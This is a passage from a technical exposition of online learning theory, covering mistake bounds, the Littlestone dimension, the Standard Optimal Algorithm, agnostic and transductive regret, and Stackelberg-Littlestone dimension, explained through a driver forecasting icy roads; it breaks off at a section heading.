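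A forecaster who picks a rule that fits the record, and replaces it only when it fails, can make many mistakes. Suppose the class contains, for each of n thermometer readings, the rule that the pass is icy at that reading and at no other. A driver who adopts the rule for reading 7 forecasts ice when the thermometer shows 7, and nature can make the road clear. Nature can do the same with each rule she adopts next, until she has made n − 1 mistakes. *Learning from Equivalence Queries, Revisited* (Braverman, Livni and colleagues, 2026) uses this class to show what a learner can lose by always committing to a rule from the class. A driver who forecasts a clear road until she first sees ice makes at most one mistake, although "always clear" isn't one of the rules.

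Instead of following a single rule, a driver using the halving algorithm lets all the rules that fit the record vote on today's state and forecasts the winner. If the forecast is wrong, the true state got no more votes than the winner, so at most half of the rules that voted were right. She discards the ones that were wrong. One rule is always right, so at least one always remains, and she makes at most log₂ |H| mistakes, where |H| is the number of rules. The argument works for any number of states.

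The winning forecasts may not form a coherent rule. Braverman and colleagues give the example of rankings, which for a commuter could be the order in which three roads ice over. Suppose the driver still considers three orders possible: A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. By two votes to one, A ices before B, B before C, and C before A, which no single order can satisfy. This would be a problem for somebody who wanted to know the order, but a player who runs POMWU only needs a forecast for today's covariates.

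The number of rules is a crude guide to difficulty. If ice forms at exactly one of infinitely many readings, log₂ |H| is infinite, yet the forecaster need make at most one mistake. The difficulty depends on how many rounds nature can keep both outcomes possible, whatever the earlier outcomes were.

### Shattered trees

Littlestone's measure of difficulty uses a binary tree. Each branching point is labeled with a value of the covariates, and its two branches are labeled with different states. A path from the top to the bottom is a possible history, a sequence of covariates with a state for each. H shatters the tree if, for every path, some rule in H fits the whole history.

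Take a thermometer with three readings, 1 being the coldest, and the four rules under which the pass is icy up to some cutoff. Put reading 2 at the top of the tree, reading 3 under "ice" and reading 1 under "clear". Every path has a rule that fits it:

| State at reading 2 | Next reading | State there | Rule that fits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ice | 3 | ice | icy at 1, 2 and 3 |
| ice | 3 | clear | icy at 1 and 2 |
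| clear | 1 | ice | icy at 1 only |
| clear | 1 | clear | never icy |

The Littlestone dimension of H, written d, is the largest depth of a complete binary tree that H shatters. A tree is complete if all its paths have the same length. In the example, d is 2. A class that shatters complete trees of every depth has infinite dimension.

*Multiclass Learnability and the ERM principle* (Daniely, Sabato and colleagues, 2013) extended the definition to any number of states. The tree stays binary, but each branching point may use a different pair of states. For example, the two states might be icy and foggy at one point, and clear and flooded at the next.

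Nature can use a shattered tree of depth d to force d mistakes on any deterministic forecaster. It starts at the top and presents the covariates there. The two branches have different states, so at least one differs from the forecast. Nature makes that state the true one and follows its branch to the next branching point. After d rounds the forecaster has made d mistakes, but some rule in H has been right in every round because H shatters the tree. Nature can choose the whole path in advance if it knows the forecasting method, since it can work out a deterministic method's forecasts.

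A shattered tree of depth d has 2^d paths. Each path is fit by some rule, and no rule fits two of them, because any two paths give different states at the point where they separate. H therefore has at least 2^d rules, so d is at most log₂ |H|, which is also the mistake bound for halving.

### The Standard Optimal Algorithm

Littlestone also found a deterministic method, the Standard Optimal Algorithm, that never makes more than d mistakes. It differs from halving only in how it chooses the forecast.

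1. Keep the set V of all rules that fit the record. At the start, V is the whole class H.
2. When today's covariates arrive, sort the rules in V into groups according to the state they give.
3. Find the Littlestone dimension of each group, and forecast the state whose group has the highest. (An empty group counts as −1.)
4. When the true state comes to light, keep only that state's group as the new V.

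Suppose V has dimension k. Each group is part of V, so its dimension is at most k. At most one group can have dimension k. If two did, one could build a tree with today's covariates at the top and, under each of the two states, a tree of depth k that the matching group shatters. V would shatter the whole tree, which has depth k + 1, and that contradicts its dimension. If a group has dimension k, the algorithm forecasts that group's state. After a wrong forecast, the group that remains therefore has dimension k − 1 or less.

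Every mistake therefore lowers the dimension of V by at least one. The dimension starts at d and can't fall below 0, because V always contains the rule that is right, so the algorithm makes at most d mistakes. Nature can force any deterministic method to make d mistakes, so d is exactly the best possible mistake bound. *Optimal Prediction Using Expert Advice and Randomized Littlestone Dimension* (Filmus, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) points out that other dimensions in learning theory typically give the difficulty of a problem only up to constant factors.

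As a small example of the algorithm, suppose the pass ices over only in a band of temperatures, because warm nights bring no ice and very cold ones are too dry. With three readings, numbered 1 to 3, there are seven possible rules: the pass is icy at none of them, at any one, at 1 and 2, at 2 and 3, or at all three. This class of rules has dimension 2.

| Morning | Reading | Dimension of the "ice" group | Dimension of the "clear" group | Forecast | True state | Icy readings under the remaining rules |
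| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | ice | clear | none; 1; 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | clear | clear | none; 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | clear (a tie) | ice | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | −1 | ice | ice | 3 |

On the first morning, four rules give ice at reading 2, and they cover every combination of ice and clear at readings 1 and 3. Nature can therefore force two later mistakes if the road is icy, but only one if it is clear. The algorithm forecasts ice, although the driver has never seen any, because if that forecast is wrong, nature can force only one more mistake. A driver who forecasts a clear road until she first sees ice can make three mistakes, one at each reading.

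Halving would have made the same forecasts here, apart from ties, but the two methods can differ. Suppose 12 rules remain. Eight of them give ice today and differ only in which one of eight other readings is icy, so this group has dimension 1. The other four give a clear road today and cover every combination at two further readings, so that group has dimension 2. Halving forecasts ice by eight votes to four, and nature can then force three mistakes, one today and two later. The Standard Optimal Algorithm forecasts a clear road and makes at most two mistakes in all.

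Step 3 is the hard part in practice. *How many mistakes does it take to learn an interval?* (Daga and Ramu, 2026) reviews work showing that it is hard in general to compute the dimension of a class from a list of its rules. The algorithm is therefore mostly a benchmark, except for classes structured enough that someone has found a formula for the dimension.

### What the dimension is for some simple classes

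**Cutoffs on a scale.** Suppose a thermometer has 1,023 readings and the pass is icy up to an unknown cutoff, which gives 1,024 rules including "always" and "never". Nature presents the middle reading and makes whichever state wasn't forecast true, leaving 512 possible cutoffs. It can do this ten times in all before only one cutoff is left, forcing a mistake each time, so d is at least 10. Since d can't exceed log₂ of the number of rules, it is exactly 10. In general, c cutoffs have dimension log₂ c, rounded down, so doubling c adds one mistake.

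If the rule is a cutoff temperature and the thermometer shows exact temperatures, nature can always present a temperature halfway between the warmest icy morning so far and the coldest clear one. Either state would still fit some cutoff, so nature can make the driver wrong every morning for as long as the game lasts. The dimension is therefore infinite, even though the rule has only one unknown number.

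This result depends on nature choosing the temperatures. If they are instead independent draws from one distribution, the driver can use any cutoff that fits the record. She can go wrong on morning t only if that morning's temperature is closer to the true cutoff than every earlier temperature on the same side. The chance of this is at most 1/t for each side, so she expects fewer than 20 mistakes over 10,000 mornings. For independent draws, the right measure of a class is its Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, the largest number of covariate values at which the class allows every combination of two states. For cutoffs it is 1.

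When nature chooses the temperatures, the driver can round them to a grid if she is willing to assume that rounding never moves a temperature across the cutoff. She can instead assume a margin, meaning that no temperature falls within some fixed distance of the cutoff. Nature can then halve the gap only finitely many times, so the dimension is finite.

According to MIT's *Topics in Multiagent Learning* (2023), a class of rules with two states has infinite dimension only if it contains cutoff structures of every size. In the lectures, the same structure appears in a game where two players each name a whole number and the higher one wins. That game has no Nash equilibrium, not even an approximate one, because each player can always do better by naming a number the other rarely exceeds.

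**Permutations.** A works crew closes one of n roads each day, in an order that repeats every n days and includes each road once. The covariate is the day of the cycle and the state is the closed road, so H contains every possible order. While at least two roads are unassigned, nature can present a new day and close a road the driver did not forecast, which forces n − 1 mistakes. She need make no more, because the last new day and any repeated day are certain, so d = n − 1. *Learning in Structured Stackelberg Games* (Balcan, Fragkia and Harris, 2026) draws the shattered tree for n = 3. With seven roads there are 5,040 orders, and the halving bound is 12 mistakes, twice the true dimension.

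For the class in which ice forms in an unknown band, Daga and Ramu found the exact dimension for every number of readings and checked the formula with the proof assistant Lean. Forcing 3, 4, 5, 6 or 7 mistakes takes at least 4, 6, 9, 13 or 19 readings, respectively. After that, each time the number of readings plus one doubles, nature can force exactly two more mistakes, one for each end of the band.

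With 1,023 readings, d is 18. A natural method is to forecast a clear road until the first ice and then search for each end of the band by repeated halving. Suppose ice first appears at reading 512. The lower end can then be any of 512 readings, and so can the upper end, so each search can lead to 9 mistakes, for a total of 19 with the first mistake. The Standard Optimal Algorithm saves one mistake by forecasting ice at reading 512 from the start. The natural method is never more than one mistake worse than optimal, and it is one worse for about half of all scales with fewer than 100,000 readings.

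A forecaster with the best possible worst case can make more mistakes on average than one without it. Daga and Ramu wrote a fast forecaster that never makes more than d mistakes on bands. They compared it with the natural method on 1,000 random bands with 1,023 readings, presenting each reading once in random order. Their forecaster made 9.0 mistakes on average and the natural method made 6.8. A driver may be better off with the natural method if the weather isn't chosen to make her forecasts wrong.

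### Randomizing

Nature's walk down the tree depends on knowing the forecast. Suppose instead that the driver forecasts ice with probability p, and that nature knows p but not the outcome of the draw. At each branching point, nature can still pick the state the driver is less likely to forecast, so the driver is wrong with probability at least 1/2. Over d rounds, nature therefore forces at least d/2 mistakes on average, as Daniely and colleagues note. A randomizing forecaster can always imitate a deterministic one, so the lowest expected number of mistakes she can guarantee is between d/2 and d.

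Filmus and colleagues showed that with two states, the best expected number of mistakes is exactly the randomized Littlestone dimension. This is half the largest average path length over all the trees that H shatters, when nature picks each branch by tossing a fair coin. Any forecast is then wrong half the time, so the expected number of mistakes is half the average path length. The tree no longer has to be complete, because a few long paths can raise the average.

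The matching algorithm keeps the same set V as before. Write R_ice and R_clear for the randomized dimensions of the two groups. If the road turns out icy, the driver has been wrong with probability 1 − p and can expect up to R_ice more mistakes. If it turns out clear, the corresponding numbers are p and R_clear. She makes the two totals equal by choosing

p = (1 + R_ice − R_clear) / 2,

or the nearest of 0 and 1 if the formula falls outside that range. In the example with three readings and a band, R_ice is 1 and R_clear is 3/4 on the first morning. She forecasts ice with probability 5/8, and her expected number of mistakes is at most 11/8 over the whole game, compared with 2 for the best deterministic method.

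The table compares the classes above.

| Class | Rules | Bound for halving | Littlestone dimension d | Best expected number with randomizing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ice up to a cutoff, 1,023 readings | 1,024 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Ice in a band, 1,023 readings | 523,777 | 18 | 18 | between 9.3 and 10 |
| A different road closed on each of 7 days | 5,040 | 12 | 6 | 4.4 |
| Ice at exactly one of 1,023 readings | 1,023 | 9 | 1 | just under 1 |

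Randomizing halves the number of mistakes for cutoffs but hardly helps when ice forms at a single reading. Nature can then keep presenting new readings and toss a coin each time to decide whether this is the icy one. Half of these games end after one round, but some go on for a long time, and the average length is close to two rounds. For the road closures, a driver who guesses evenly among the k roads still unassigned is wrong with probability 1 − 1/k. She can't improve on this if the crew chose its order at random, so she makes 4.4 mistakes on average over the seven days.

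### What forced mistakes cost in the game

A forced mistake hurts the player only if it increases her loss. In the simplest game where it does, each state has one matching action with loss 0, and every other action has loss 1. The benchmark for contextual regret uses the matching action in each state, so its total loss is 0.

Nature can again follow a path down a shattered tree of depth d. Each branching point has two possible states, each matched by a different action. The player's mixed strategy gives at least one of these actions a probability of 1/2 or less, and nature picks the state which that action matches, so the player's expected loss in that round is at least 1/2. After d rounds her contextual regret is at least d/2, and later rounds can't reduce it because the benchmark's loss is always zero.

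The argument holds however the player plays, even if she randomizes, ignores the forecasts, or knows all the costs in advance, and even though one rule in H is always right. If costs instead run from −1 to 1, with −1 for the matching action, nature can force a regret of d. The earlier comparison with an otherwise identical player who always knows the state showed that each wrong forecast adds at most 2 to regret. With the Standard Optimal Algorithm as forecaster, wrong forecasts therefore add at most 2d in total, which is within a factor of two of the regret nature can force.

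With two states and two actions, even that factor disappears. Taking the valley with probability p is then the same as forecasting ice with probability p, so the regret that nature can force is twice the randomized dimension. For a cutoff among 1,023 readings, this is 10. A driver who uses the randomized algorithm of Filmus and colleagues makes at most 5 mistakes on average, so at 2 per mistake their average regret is also at most 10. In games where one action is good in several states, the dimension can overstate the regret. Balcan and colleagues construct a game with infinite Littlestone dimension in which the player can still learn to play optimally. A later section covers their remedy.

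These mistakes add little to the regret bound against arbitrary opponents. With five routes, two states and 10,000 mornings, a driver with a perfect forecaster has a regret bound of about 718, and the ten mistakes for an unknown cutoff add 20. They matter more when every player is learning. If two such drivers both run POMWU, the bound on the sum of their regrets is about 107 however long they drive, and 80 of that comes from the twenty mistakes they may make between them.

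## How many mistakes must be expected when no rule is always right?

A driver whose thermometer sometimes fails needs a guarantee that holds even when no rule is always right. Learning theorists call this case the agnostic setting.

We now compare the forecaster with the best rule in the hypothesis class H, picked in hindsight, and let k be the number of mornings on which that rule would have been wrong. The forecaster tries to keep its own number of mistakes, L, close to k. Researchers call L − k the forecaster's regret, but it counts wrong forecasts, not the losses they cause, so "excess mistakes" is a safer name here. When k = 0, some rule in H is always right, which is the realizable case.

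A deterministic forecaster can't keep the excess small, for the same reason that no deterministic way of choosing actions has low regret. If two rules give different states at some reading, nature can present that reading every morning and choose one of those two states that differs from the forecast. The forecaster is then wrong all T times, while the better rule is wrong at most T/2 times. As Filmus and colleagues note, a forecaster therefore has to randomize unless H contains only one rule. From here on, nature fixes each state without knowing the outcome of the forecaster's draw, and L is the expected number of mistakes when the forecaster randomizes.

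### Rules as experts

If H is finite, the driver can run Hedge with the rules in place of actions. Each rule has a cost of 1 when it is wrong and 0 when it is right. Each morning she draws a rule according to the weights and forecasts the state it gives. Any forecasting method can take the place of a rule, and such a method is usually called an expert. With N experts, the excess is at most √(T ln N / 2), which is half the bound given earlier for Hedge because a sharper version of the same proof replaces η²/2 with η²/8. If the rules forecast ice up to an unknown cutoff among 1,023 readings, N is 1,024, and the excess over 10,000 mornings is at most 186.

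This says nothing about an infinite class. In 2009 Ben-David, Pál and Shalev-Shwartz gave a bound that depends on the Littlestone dimension d instead, and Daniely and colleagues extended it to more than two states. The idea is to build a finite set of experts that can imitate every rule in H:

1. Each expert starts with a list of at most d mornings, with a state written next to each.
2. It runs its own copy of the Standard Optimal Algorithm. On a morning that isn't on its list, it repeats the copy's forecast and then tells the copy that this forecast was right.
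3. On a morning that is on its list, it forecasts the state written there and tells the copy that this was the true state.

The experts never look at the real states. Only Hedge does, when it updates their weights.

To see why this works, take the best rule h and imagine a world in which h is always right. There the Standard Optimal Algorithm makes at most d mistakes. One of the experts has exactly those mornings on its list, with the states that h gives. Its copy sees the same history as in the imaginary world, so the expert agrees with h every morning and is wrong exactly k times. There are at most (Tm)^d lists, and Hedge's bound gives

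L ≤ k + √( d T ln(Tm) / 2 ).

This is the agnostic bound that Capitaine and colleagues quote for their forecasters. If ice forms at exactly one of infinitely many readings, d is 1 and the excess over 10,000 mornings is at most 223. For the 1,024 cutoffs, d is 10 and the formula gives 704, so the driver does better by running Hedge directly on the rules.

### How much of the excess is unavoidable

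Nature can force an excess of order √(dT). It starts at the top of a shattered tree of depth d, presents the covariates there for T/d mornings, and tosses a fair coin for the state each morning. Then it follows the branch of whichever state came up more often and does the same at the next point. Any forecaster is wrong on half the mornings on average. Some rule in H gives the more common state at every point on the path, so it is wrong only when the less common state comes up. In the n = T/d tosses at each point, that happens on average about √(n/(2π)) fewer times than n/2. With d = 10 and 10,000 mornings, the best rule makes about 126 fewer mistakes than the forecaster. For cutoffs, the best possible guarantee on the excess therefore lies between 126 and 186.

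Earlier bounds left a gap of a factor of √(ln T) between the upper and lower bounds for general classes. Alon, Ben-Eliezer and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Laws of Large Numbers and Optimal Regret in Online Classification*, closed it for two states by showing that the optimal excess is of order √(dT) for every class. They did so by studying how large a random sample must be if an adversary picks each new item after seeing which earlier ones went into the sample. A similar problem arises when a navigation service estimates traffic from a sample of drivers, because its advice changes where people drive. A sample of order d/ε², plus a term for the probability of failure, is enough to estimate the frequency of every set in a family to within ε. Both the sample size and the excess depend on how closely the rules in a class can follow coin tosses along a tree.

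The worst case behind √(dT) is a world of coin tosses, where even the best rule is wrong almost half the time. A driver with a decent thermometer is better off than that. Filmus and colleagues show, again for two states, that the optimal number of mistakes is

k + order ( √(kd) + d ) for randomized forecasters, and

2k + order ( √(kd) + d ) for deterministic ones.

The bound of Filmus and colleagues does not depend on the number of rounds, T. Their optimal forecasters allow each rule k mistakes and drop it at the next one. Otherwise they proceed as in the realizable case, using a version of the Littlestone dimension that accounts for how many mistakes each rule has left. For the two rules "always icy" and "always clear", Filmus and colleagues give an exact formula. When k = 100, it gives 105.7 expected mistakes, compared with up to 201 for a deterministic forecaster.

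The 2k for deterministic forecasters comes from the top of the tree, where nature contradicts the forecaster 2k + 1 times. The less common state has then occurred at most k times. Nature next follows the branch for the more common state and contradicts the forecaster at each of the remaining d − 1 levels, which makes 2k + d mistakes in all. The table compares this total with Hedge on the 1,024 cutoffs over 10,000 mornings. In the third column, the driver knows k and picks the best learning rate for it.

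| Mistakes of the best rule (k) | Hedge, learning rate tuned to T: at most | Hedge, learning rate tuned to k: at most | Deterministic forecaster: nature can force |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 196 | 31 | 30 |
| 100 | 286 | 145 | 210 |
| 1,000 | 1,186 | 1,125 | 2,010 |
| 2,500 | 2,686 | 2,693 | 5,010 |

In the last row, the best rule is right three times out of four, but a deterministic forecaster can't guarantee being right more than half the time.

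Nobody knows k in advance, so Filmus and colleagues run one optimal forecaster for every possible k and use another expert algorithm to combine them. This adds a logarithmic factor under the square root.

### Covariates known in advance

So far, nature could choose each morning's covariates after seeing the earlier forecasts, but sometimes the covariates are public long in advance. Hanneke, Moran and Shafer (2023), in *A Trichotomy for Transductive Online Learning*, give the example of an airport that knows its flight schedule but not which days will be busy enough to need extra passport officers. A driver whose road floods above some unknown tide height is in the same position if she has the tide table. Learning theorists call this setting transductive.

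Suppose the table lists exact heights for 10,000 mornings. The class of all cutoffs has infinite Littlestone dimension, so without the table nature could make her wrong every day. With it, she only has to find which of the 10,001 intervals marked off by the listed heights contains the cutoff, and the halving algorithm makes at most 13 mistakes. Nature can still force 13 by listing the middle height first, then the two quarter points, then the eighths, and so on. Each of these groups contains one height between the highest dry one and the lowest flooded one so far, and nature can make her forecast wrong there.

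Hanneke and colleagues show that, in the realizable case with two states, the worst-case number of mistakes can grow in only three ways:

- It equals T if the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension is infinite. Nature can then list T covariate values at which every combination of states is possible, and the list is no help.
- It grows like log T if the VC dimension is finite but the Littlestone dimension is infinite, as with the tides.
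- It stays below a constant if the Littlestone dimension is finite.

The logarithm appears because halving rules out at least half of the remaining patterns of states with each mistake. A class with VC dimension v can produce at most (eT/v)^v different patterns on a list of T mornings. For flooding in an unknown band of heights, there are about 50 million patterns, so the player makes at most 25 mistakes. The same three cases hold for any finite number of states, with a suitable replacement for the VC dimension.

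*Optimal Mistake Bounds for Transductive Online Learning* (Chase, Hanneke and colleagues, 2025) settled how much the list helps when d is finite, a question that had been open for thirty years. Even with the list, the number of mistakes is at least of order √d for every class, and for some classes it is of that order. Earlier work had left this minimum between log d and 2d/3.

In the proof of the lower bound, if nature contradicts the driver when nearly all remaining rules agree with her, only a few rules are left and it can't force many more mistakes. So it contradicts her only when each state still has a reasonable share of the rules, and otherwise it picks the state that most rules predict. It starts with 2^d rules and a list of about 2^√d mornings, constructed so that only one rule fits at the end. With the right threshold for a reasonable share, the mornings without a forced mistake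 barely reduce the number of rules, and each forced mistake divides it by at most about 2^√d. Getting from 2^d rules down to one therefore takes about √d mistakes.

The square root is the best case, and the list does not always help. For cutoffs among 1,023 readings, nature can force ten mistakes with or without it. If nature fixes the covariates in advance but reveals them one at a time, it can still force d mistakes on a deterministic forecaster, so it also matters that the driver sees the list.

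A bound for the worst list can also be too high for a particular one. Suppose a pass closes once the snow reaches some whole number of centimetres. The cutoff could be any whole number, so the worst-case number of mistakes grows like log T. But suppose the driver forecasts an open pass until the first closure. If that happens at 40 centimetres, only 40 cutoffs remain and she makes at most five more mistakes. Hanneke and Wang (2026), in *Universal Multiclass Transductive Online Learning*, study mistakes sequence by sequence. They find that for every class that can be learned with a list at all, the count either stays bounded on each sequence or grows like log T.

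The list also helps in the agnostic case. The driver with the tide table can run Hedge on the 10,001 patterns, which keeps her excess to at most 215. Without the table, no guarantee was possible. In general, Hanneke and colleagues put the optimal excess between order √(vT) and order √(vT log(T/v)).

### Covariates that somebody can predict

A list of future covariates can be wrong, as a tide table is when a storm changes the water level. In *Online Classification with Predictions*, Raman and Tewari (2024) give the forecaster a predictor of all future covariates, which revises its predictions whenever it gets one wrong. The forecaster's expected number of mistakes is never worse than the worst-case guarantee and improves with the quality of these predictions. If the number of wrong predictions grows more slowly than the number of rounds T, every class that is learnable when the covariates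 are known in advance is also learnable with these predictions.

In a crude approach, the driver treats the current predictions as known covariates and uses a method designed for them. Each time a prediction fails, she restarts the method with the revised predictions. With E failures, she makes at most E + 1 times as many mistakes as she would with correct predictions. For the tides, correct predictions would allow 13 mistakes, so 20 storms in 10,000 mornings would allow 21 × 13 = 273.

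Raman and Tewari count any difference between a prediction and the outcome as a failure, so a tide one millimetre above its predicted height counts as much as a storm. The player could round the heights to a grid, but if the rule still works after rounding and the grid has 1,023 values, the Littlestone dimension d is 10 and she needs no predictions. Predictions are useful for classes whose VC dimension is small and whose Littlestone dimension is large even after rounding.

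### What the forecasts cost to compute

For d = 10, two states and 10,000 mornings, the construction with lists needs about 3 × 10³³ experts. Its experts also run the Standard Optimal Algorithm, which relies on Littlestone dimensions, and even approximating these is intractable in general. In practice, people fit models by empirical risk minimization (ERM), in which a program returns the rule with the fewest errors on a data set.

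*Tradeoffs between Mistakes and ERM Oracle Calls* (Attias, Hanneke and Ramaswami, 2025) studies what a forecaster can achieve if such a program is its only access to H. In the realizable case, the forecaster can be forced into order 2^d mistakes, however many calls it makes, so for d = 10 the scale is a thousand mistakes rather than ten. In the agnostic case, the excess is at least of order √(T 2^d). These bounds apply to a forecaster that doesn't know what the class looks like. A driver who knows that she is looking for a cutoff doesn't need the program, because she only has to remember the warmest icy reading and the coldest clear one.

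With a list of covariates, Attias and colleagues can avoid exponential computation, even with a weaker program that only checks whether some rule fits a data set. The driver goes through the list, extends every pattern found so far by each possible state, and keeps the extensions that some rule fits. This gives her all the patterns, so she can then use the best method for known covariates. Finding them takes order T^(v+1) calls to the program, or about a hundred million for the tide table.

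The exponent is a problem when v is large. Wu (2026), in *The Complexity of Oracle-Efficient Realizable Transductive Learning*, considers forecasters who know the list and may make any number of ERM calls that is polynomial in T. For some classes of N rules they still make order √(T log N) mistakes, even though one rule is always right. Take 10,000 mornings and 2^100 rules. Halving makes at most 100 mistakes, while √(T log N) is 1,000. (The VC dimension of Wu's classes grows with T, so there is no conflict with the result of Attias and colleagues.)

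A method that needs much less computation achieves a rate of order √(T log N) without assuming that any rule is always right. *Random playout* fills in the states of all future mornings by coin toss. It then uses two ERM calls each morning to compute the fewest errors any rule makes on the whole sequence, once supposing today is icy and once supposing it is clear. It forecasts the state with fewer errors, tossing a coin if they tie. *Efficient Transductive Online Learning via Randomized Rounding* (2011) concludes that anyone who can fit models efficiently to past data can also forecast efficiently when the covariates are known. Wu's result implies that a forecaster who relies on ERM can't in general achieve a better rate when a perfect rule exists.

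### Back in the game

Each wrong forecast adds at most 2 to a player's contextual regret. With a perfect forecaster, a driver with five routes and two states had a regret bound of about 718 over 10,000 mornings. If she instead has to learn a cutoff for thermometer readings, and even the best cutoff gives the wrong forecast on 100 mornings, the table shows that tuned Hedge makes at most 145 mistakes. These add 290 to her bound, raising it to about 1,008. If she had known the best cutoff from the start, its 100 mistakes would still have added 200.

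More generally, when k is larger than d, √(kd) is smaller than k, so the optimal L is at most a constant multiple of k. Learning the rule then adds at most a constant multiple of the mistakes the rule itself makes, and how fast L grows depends on whether H contains a rule that is rarely wrong.

If k grows no faster than √T, the driver can keep L to order √T. The table shows how the regret bounds grow with T in this case, in the realizable case, and when the error rate is fixed. The last column compares the driver with a twin who always knows the state.

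| Wrong forecasts L | One player, everyone learning (Proposition 6) | Sum over players, everyone learning (Proposition 7) | One player, arbitrary opponents (Proposition 8) | One player, arbitrary opponents (twin argument) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| constant | T^(1/4) | constant | √T | √T |
| order √T | T^(5/8) | √T | T^(3/4) | √T |
| fixed share of T | T | T | T | T |

The twin argument holds for all opponents, including those who are learning. In the middle row, a player is therefore better off tuning for the worst case, which gives √T, than relying on the published rate of T^(5/8) for games in which every player is learning. The learning rates in Propositions 6 and 8 also depend on L, and so on k, which nobody in the agnostic setting knows until the game is over.

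None of the average-regret bounds in the bottom row goes to zero. If the best rule is wrong on 1% of mornings, the bound from the twin argument stays at or above 0.02 per morning however long the driver plays. A sharper analysis can't remove this, because in the earlier example with uninformative mornings, every algorithm has exactly this loss when 2% of the mornings are uninformative. The driver then needs a different benchmark or a different way of using her forecasts, which a later section covers.

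## When is a wrong forecast harmless?

The bounds so far charge a player up to 2 for every wrong forecast, but some wrong forecasts cost nothing. A driver who forecasts fog on an icy morning loses nothing if the valley is the right road in both kinds of weather. For a player who runs POMWU, the actual cost is easy to write down. Compare her again with a twin who always knows the state. The two act differently only when her forecast is wrong, so

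driver's contextual regret = twin's contextual regret + Σ (cost of the forecast copy's strategy − cost of the true copy's strategy),

where the sum runs over the wrong forecasts. The bound 2L replaces every term in this sum by its largest possible value. A term is zero if both copies recommend the same strategy, or if the roads happen to cost the same that morning. It is negative if the wrong copy gets lucky.

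Some wrong forecasts are harmless, so the number of mistakes is only an upper limit on the harm. The Littlestone dimension, which is the number of mistakes nature can force when some rule is always right, is also only an upper limit. Balcan and colleagues found a dimension that measures the harm directly, though for a simpler kind of game.

### A leader who knows the payoffs

In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to a mixed strategy, and a follower sees the commitment and picks a best response. For example, a park ranger commits to a patrol plan, and a poacher scouts it out. In the structured Stackelberg games of Balcan and colleagues, the follower can be one of several types with different payoffs, and the type may change from round to round. Before committing, the ranger sees covariates such as the season or camera footage. Some rule in her hypothesis class always predicts the type correctly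 from these covariates, and she learns the type after each round. The type therefore serves as the state of nature.

The ranger knows the payoffs of every type in advance, or at least how each type would respond to any patrol. If she forecasts the type correctly, she can compute her best commitment the first time she meets that type. She therefore needs no separate learner for each state, and the term √(m T ln K) for learning the costs disappears from her regret. Her remaining regret comes from not knowing the type, and it can stay below a constant however long the game lasts.

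It matters a great deal whether the leader knows the payoffs. *Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Games With Unknown Follower's Types* (Bollini, Bacchiocchi et al., 2026) studies a leader who doesn't know them and faces types drawn at random from an unknown distribution. If she sees only the follower's action after each round, no algorithm can guarantee that her average regret goes to zero. If she also sees the type, she can keep her total regret over T rounds to about √T.

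### Infinite dimension, nothing to learn

Balcan and colleagues construct a game in which nature can make the leader's forecast wrong in every round without reducing her payoff. In one version, the leader is a ranger who patrols the north or the south of a park, and a poacher enters from one side. A northern patrol earns her 1 if the poacher comes from the north and 0.5 if he comes from the south. A southern patrol earns her 0.25 if he comes from the north and 0.75 if he comes from the south.

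The covariates are a flag, 0 or 1, and a reading between 0 and 1. Type 1 always prefers the north and type 2 the south, whatever the patrol. Type 3 prefers the north when the flag is 0 and the south when it is 1, and type 4 does the opposite. Every rule in the hypothesis class has two cutoffs, γ₁ below 1/2 and γ₂ at or above it:

| Reading | Type if the flag is 0 | Type if the flag is 1 | Poacher enters from | Best patrol |
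| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| below γ₁ | 1 | 1 | north | north |
| from γ₁ to 1/2 | 3 | 4 | north | north |
| from 1/2 to γ₂ | 4 | 3 | south | south |
| above γ₂ | 2 | 2 | south | south |

To forecast the type, the ranger has to find two exact cutoffs, and the Littlestone dimension of such a class is infinite. But she doesn't need to know the type, because patrolling the north if the reading is below 1/2 and the south otherwise is optimal under every rule in the class.

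In this example she could make the Littlestone dimension a useful measure by relabeling each type with the patrol it calls for, because all the rules then become the same rule. Relabeling doesn't help in general, since two types may call for patrols that differ only slightly. Giving them different labels counts a nearly harmless mistake in full, while giving them the same label ignores a real loss. A better measure has to weigh mistakes by the loss they cause. A driver who runs POMWU also can't relabel in advance, because she learns which states call for the same road only by playing.

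### The Stackelberg-Littlestone dimension

When the covariates are z and the type is j, the leader's loss from playing the mixed strategy x is r(z, x, j), the best payoff she could have had against that type minus the payoff she got. Payoffs lie between 0 and 1, so she loses at most 1 per round.

Balcan and colleagues again use shattered trees, with types in place of states. A branching point s, with covariates z_s, may now have more than two branches, and every point has a weight:

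- A point at the end of a path has weight 0.
- Any other point has weight ρ(s) = min_x max_j [ r(z_s, x, j) + ρ(s_j) ], where j runs over the branches and s_j is the point at the end of branch j.

The Stackelberg-Littlestone dimension is the largest weight at the top of any finite tree that the class shatters, or the supremum if there is no largest. The weight of a point is the regret that nature can force from there on. Whatever strategy x the leader plays at a point s, the definition guarantees a branch j for which the loss in the current round plus the weight of the next point is at least ρ(s), the weight of s. Nature makes type j the true one and moves down that branch. By the end of the path, the leader has lost at least the weight at the top, so no algorithm that picks its mixed strategy deterministically can guarantee less regret than the dimension.

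Like Littlestone's Standard Optimal Algorithm, the matching algorithm keeps and narrows down a set V of rules that fit the record. Today's covariates z divide V into groups, one for each type j, which the two algorithms use differently. In the matching algorithm, the leader finds the Stackelberg-Littlestone dimension D_j of each group and plays the strategy x that minimizes the largest of the sums r(z, x, j) + D_j.

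She never names a type. She balances what she may lose today against what nature could still take from her later. With her choice of x, the largest sum can't exceed the dimension of V, because putting z on top of the groups' heaviest trees gives a tree that V shatters, with that sum as its weight. So whatever the true type turns out to be,

today's loss + dimension of the new V ≤ dimension of the old V.

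The losses over all rounds therefore add up to at most the dimension of the whole class. Nature can force a loss of that size, so the dimension is the lowest regret the leader can guarantee.

The best regret never exceeds the Littlestone dimension d, because a leader who trusts the forecasts of the Standard Optimal Algorithm makes at most d mistakes and loses at most 1 on each. This simpler method is also easier to run. For a known type, the leader finds her best commitment by solving one linear program for each action of the follower. Any fast forecaster therefore gives her a fast method, though not necessarily one with the lowest regret.

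### Three gangs in an unknown order

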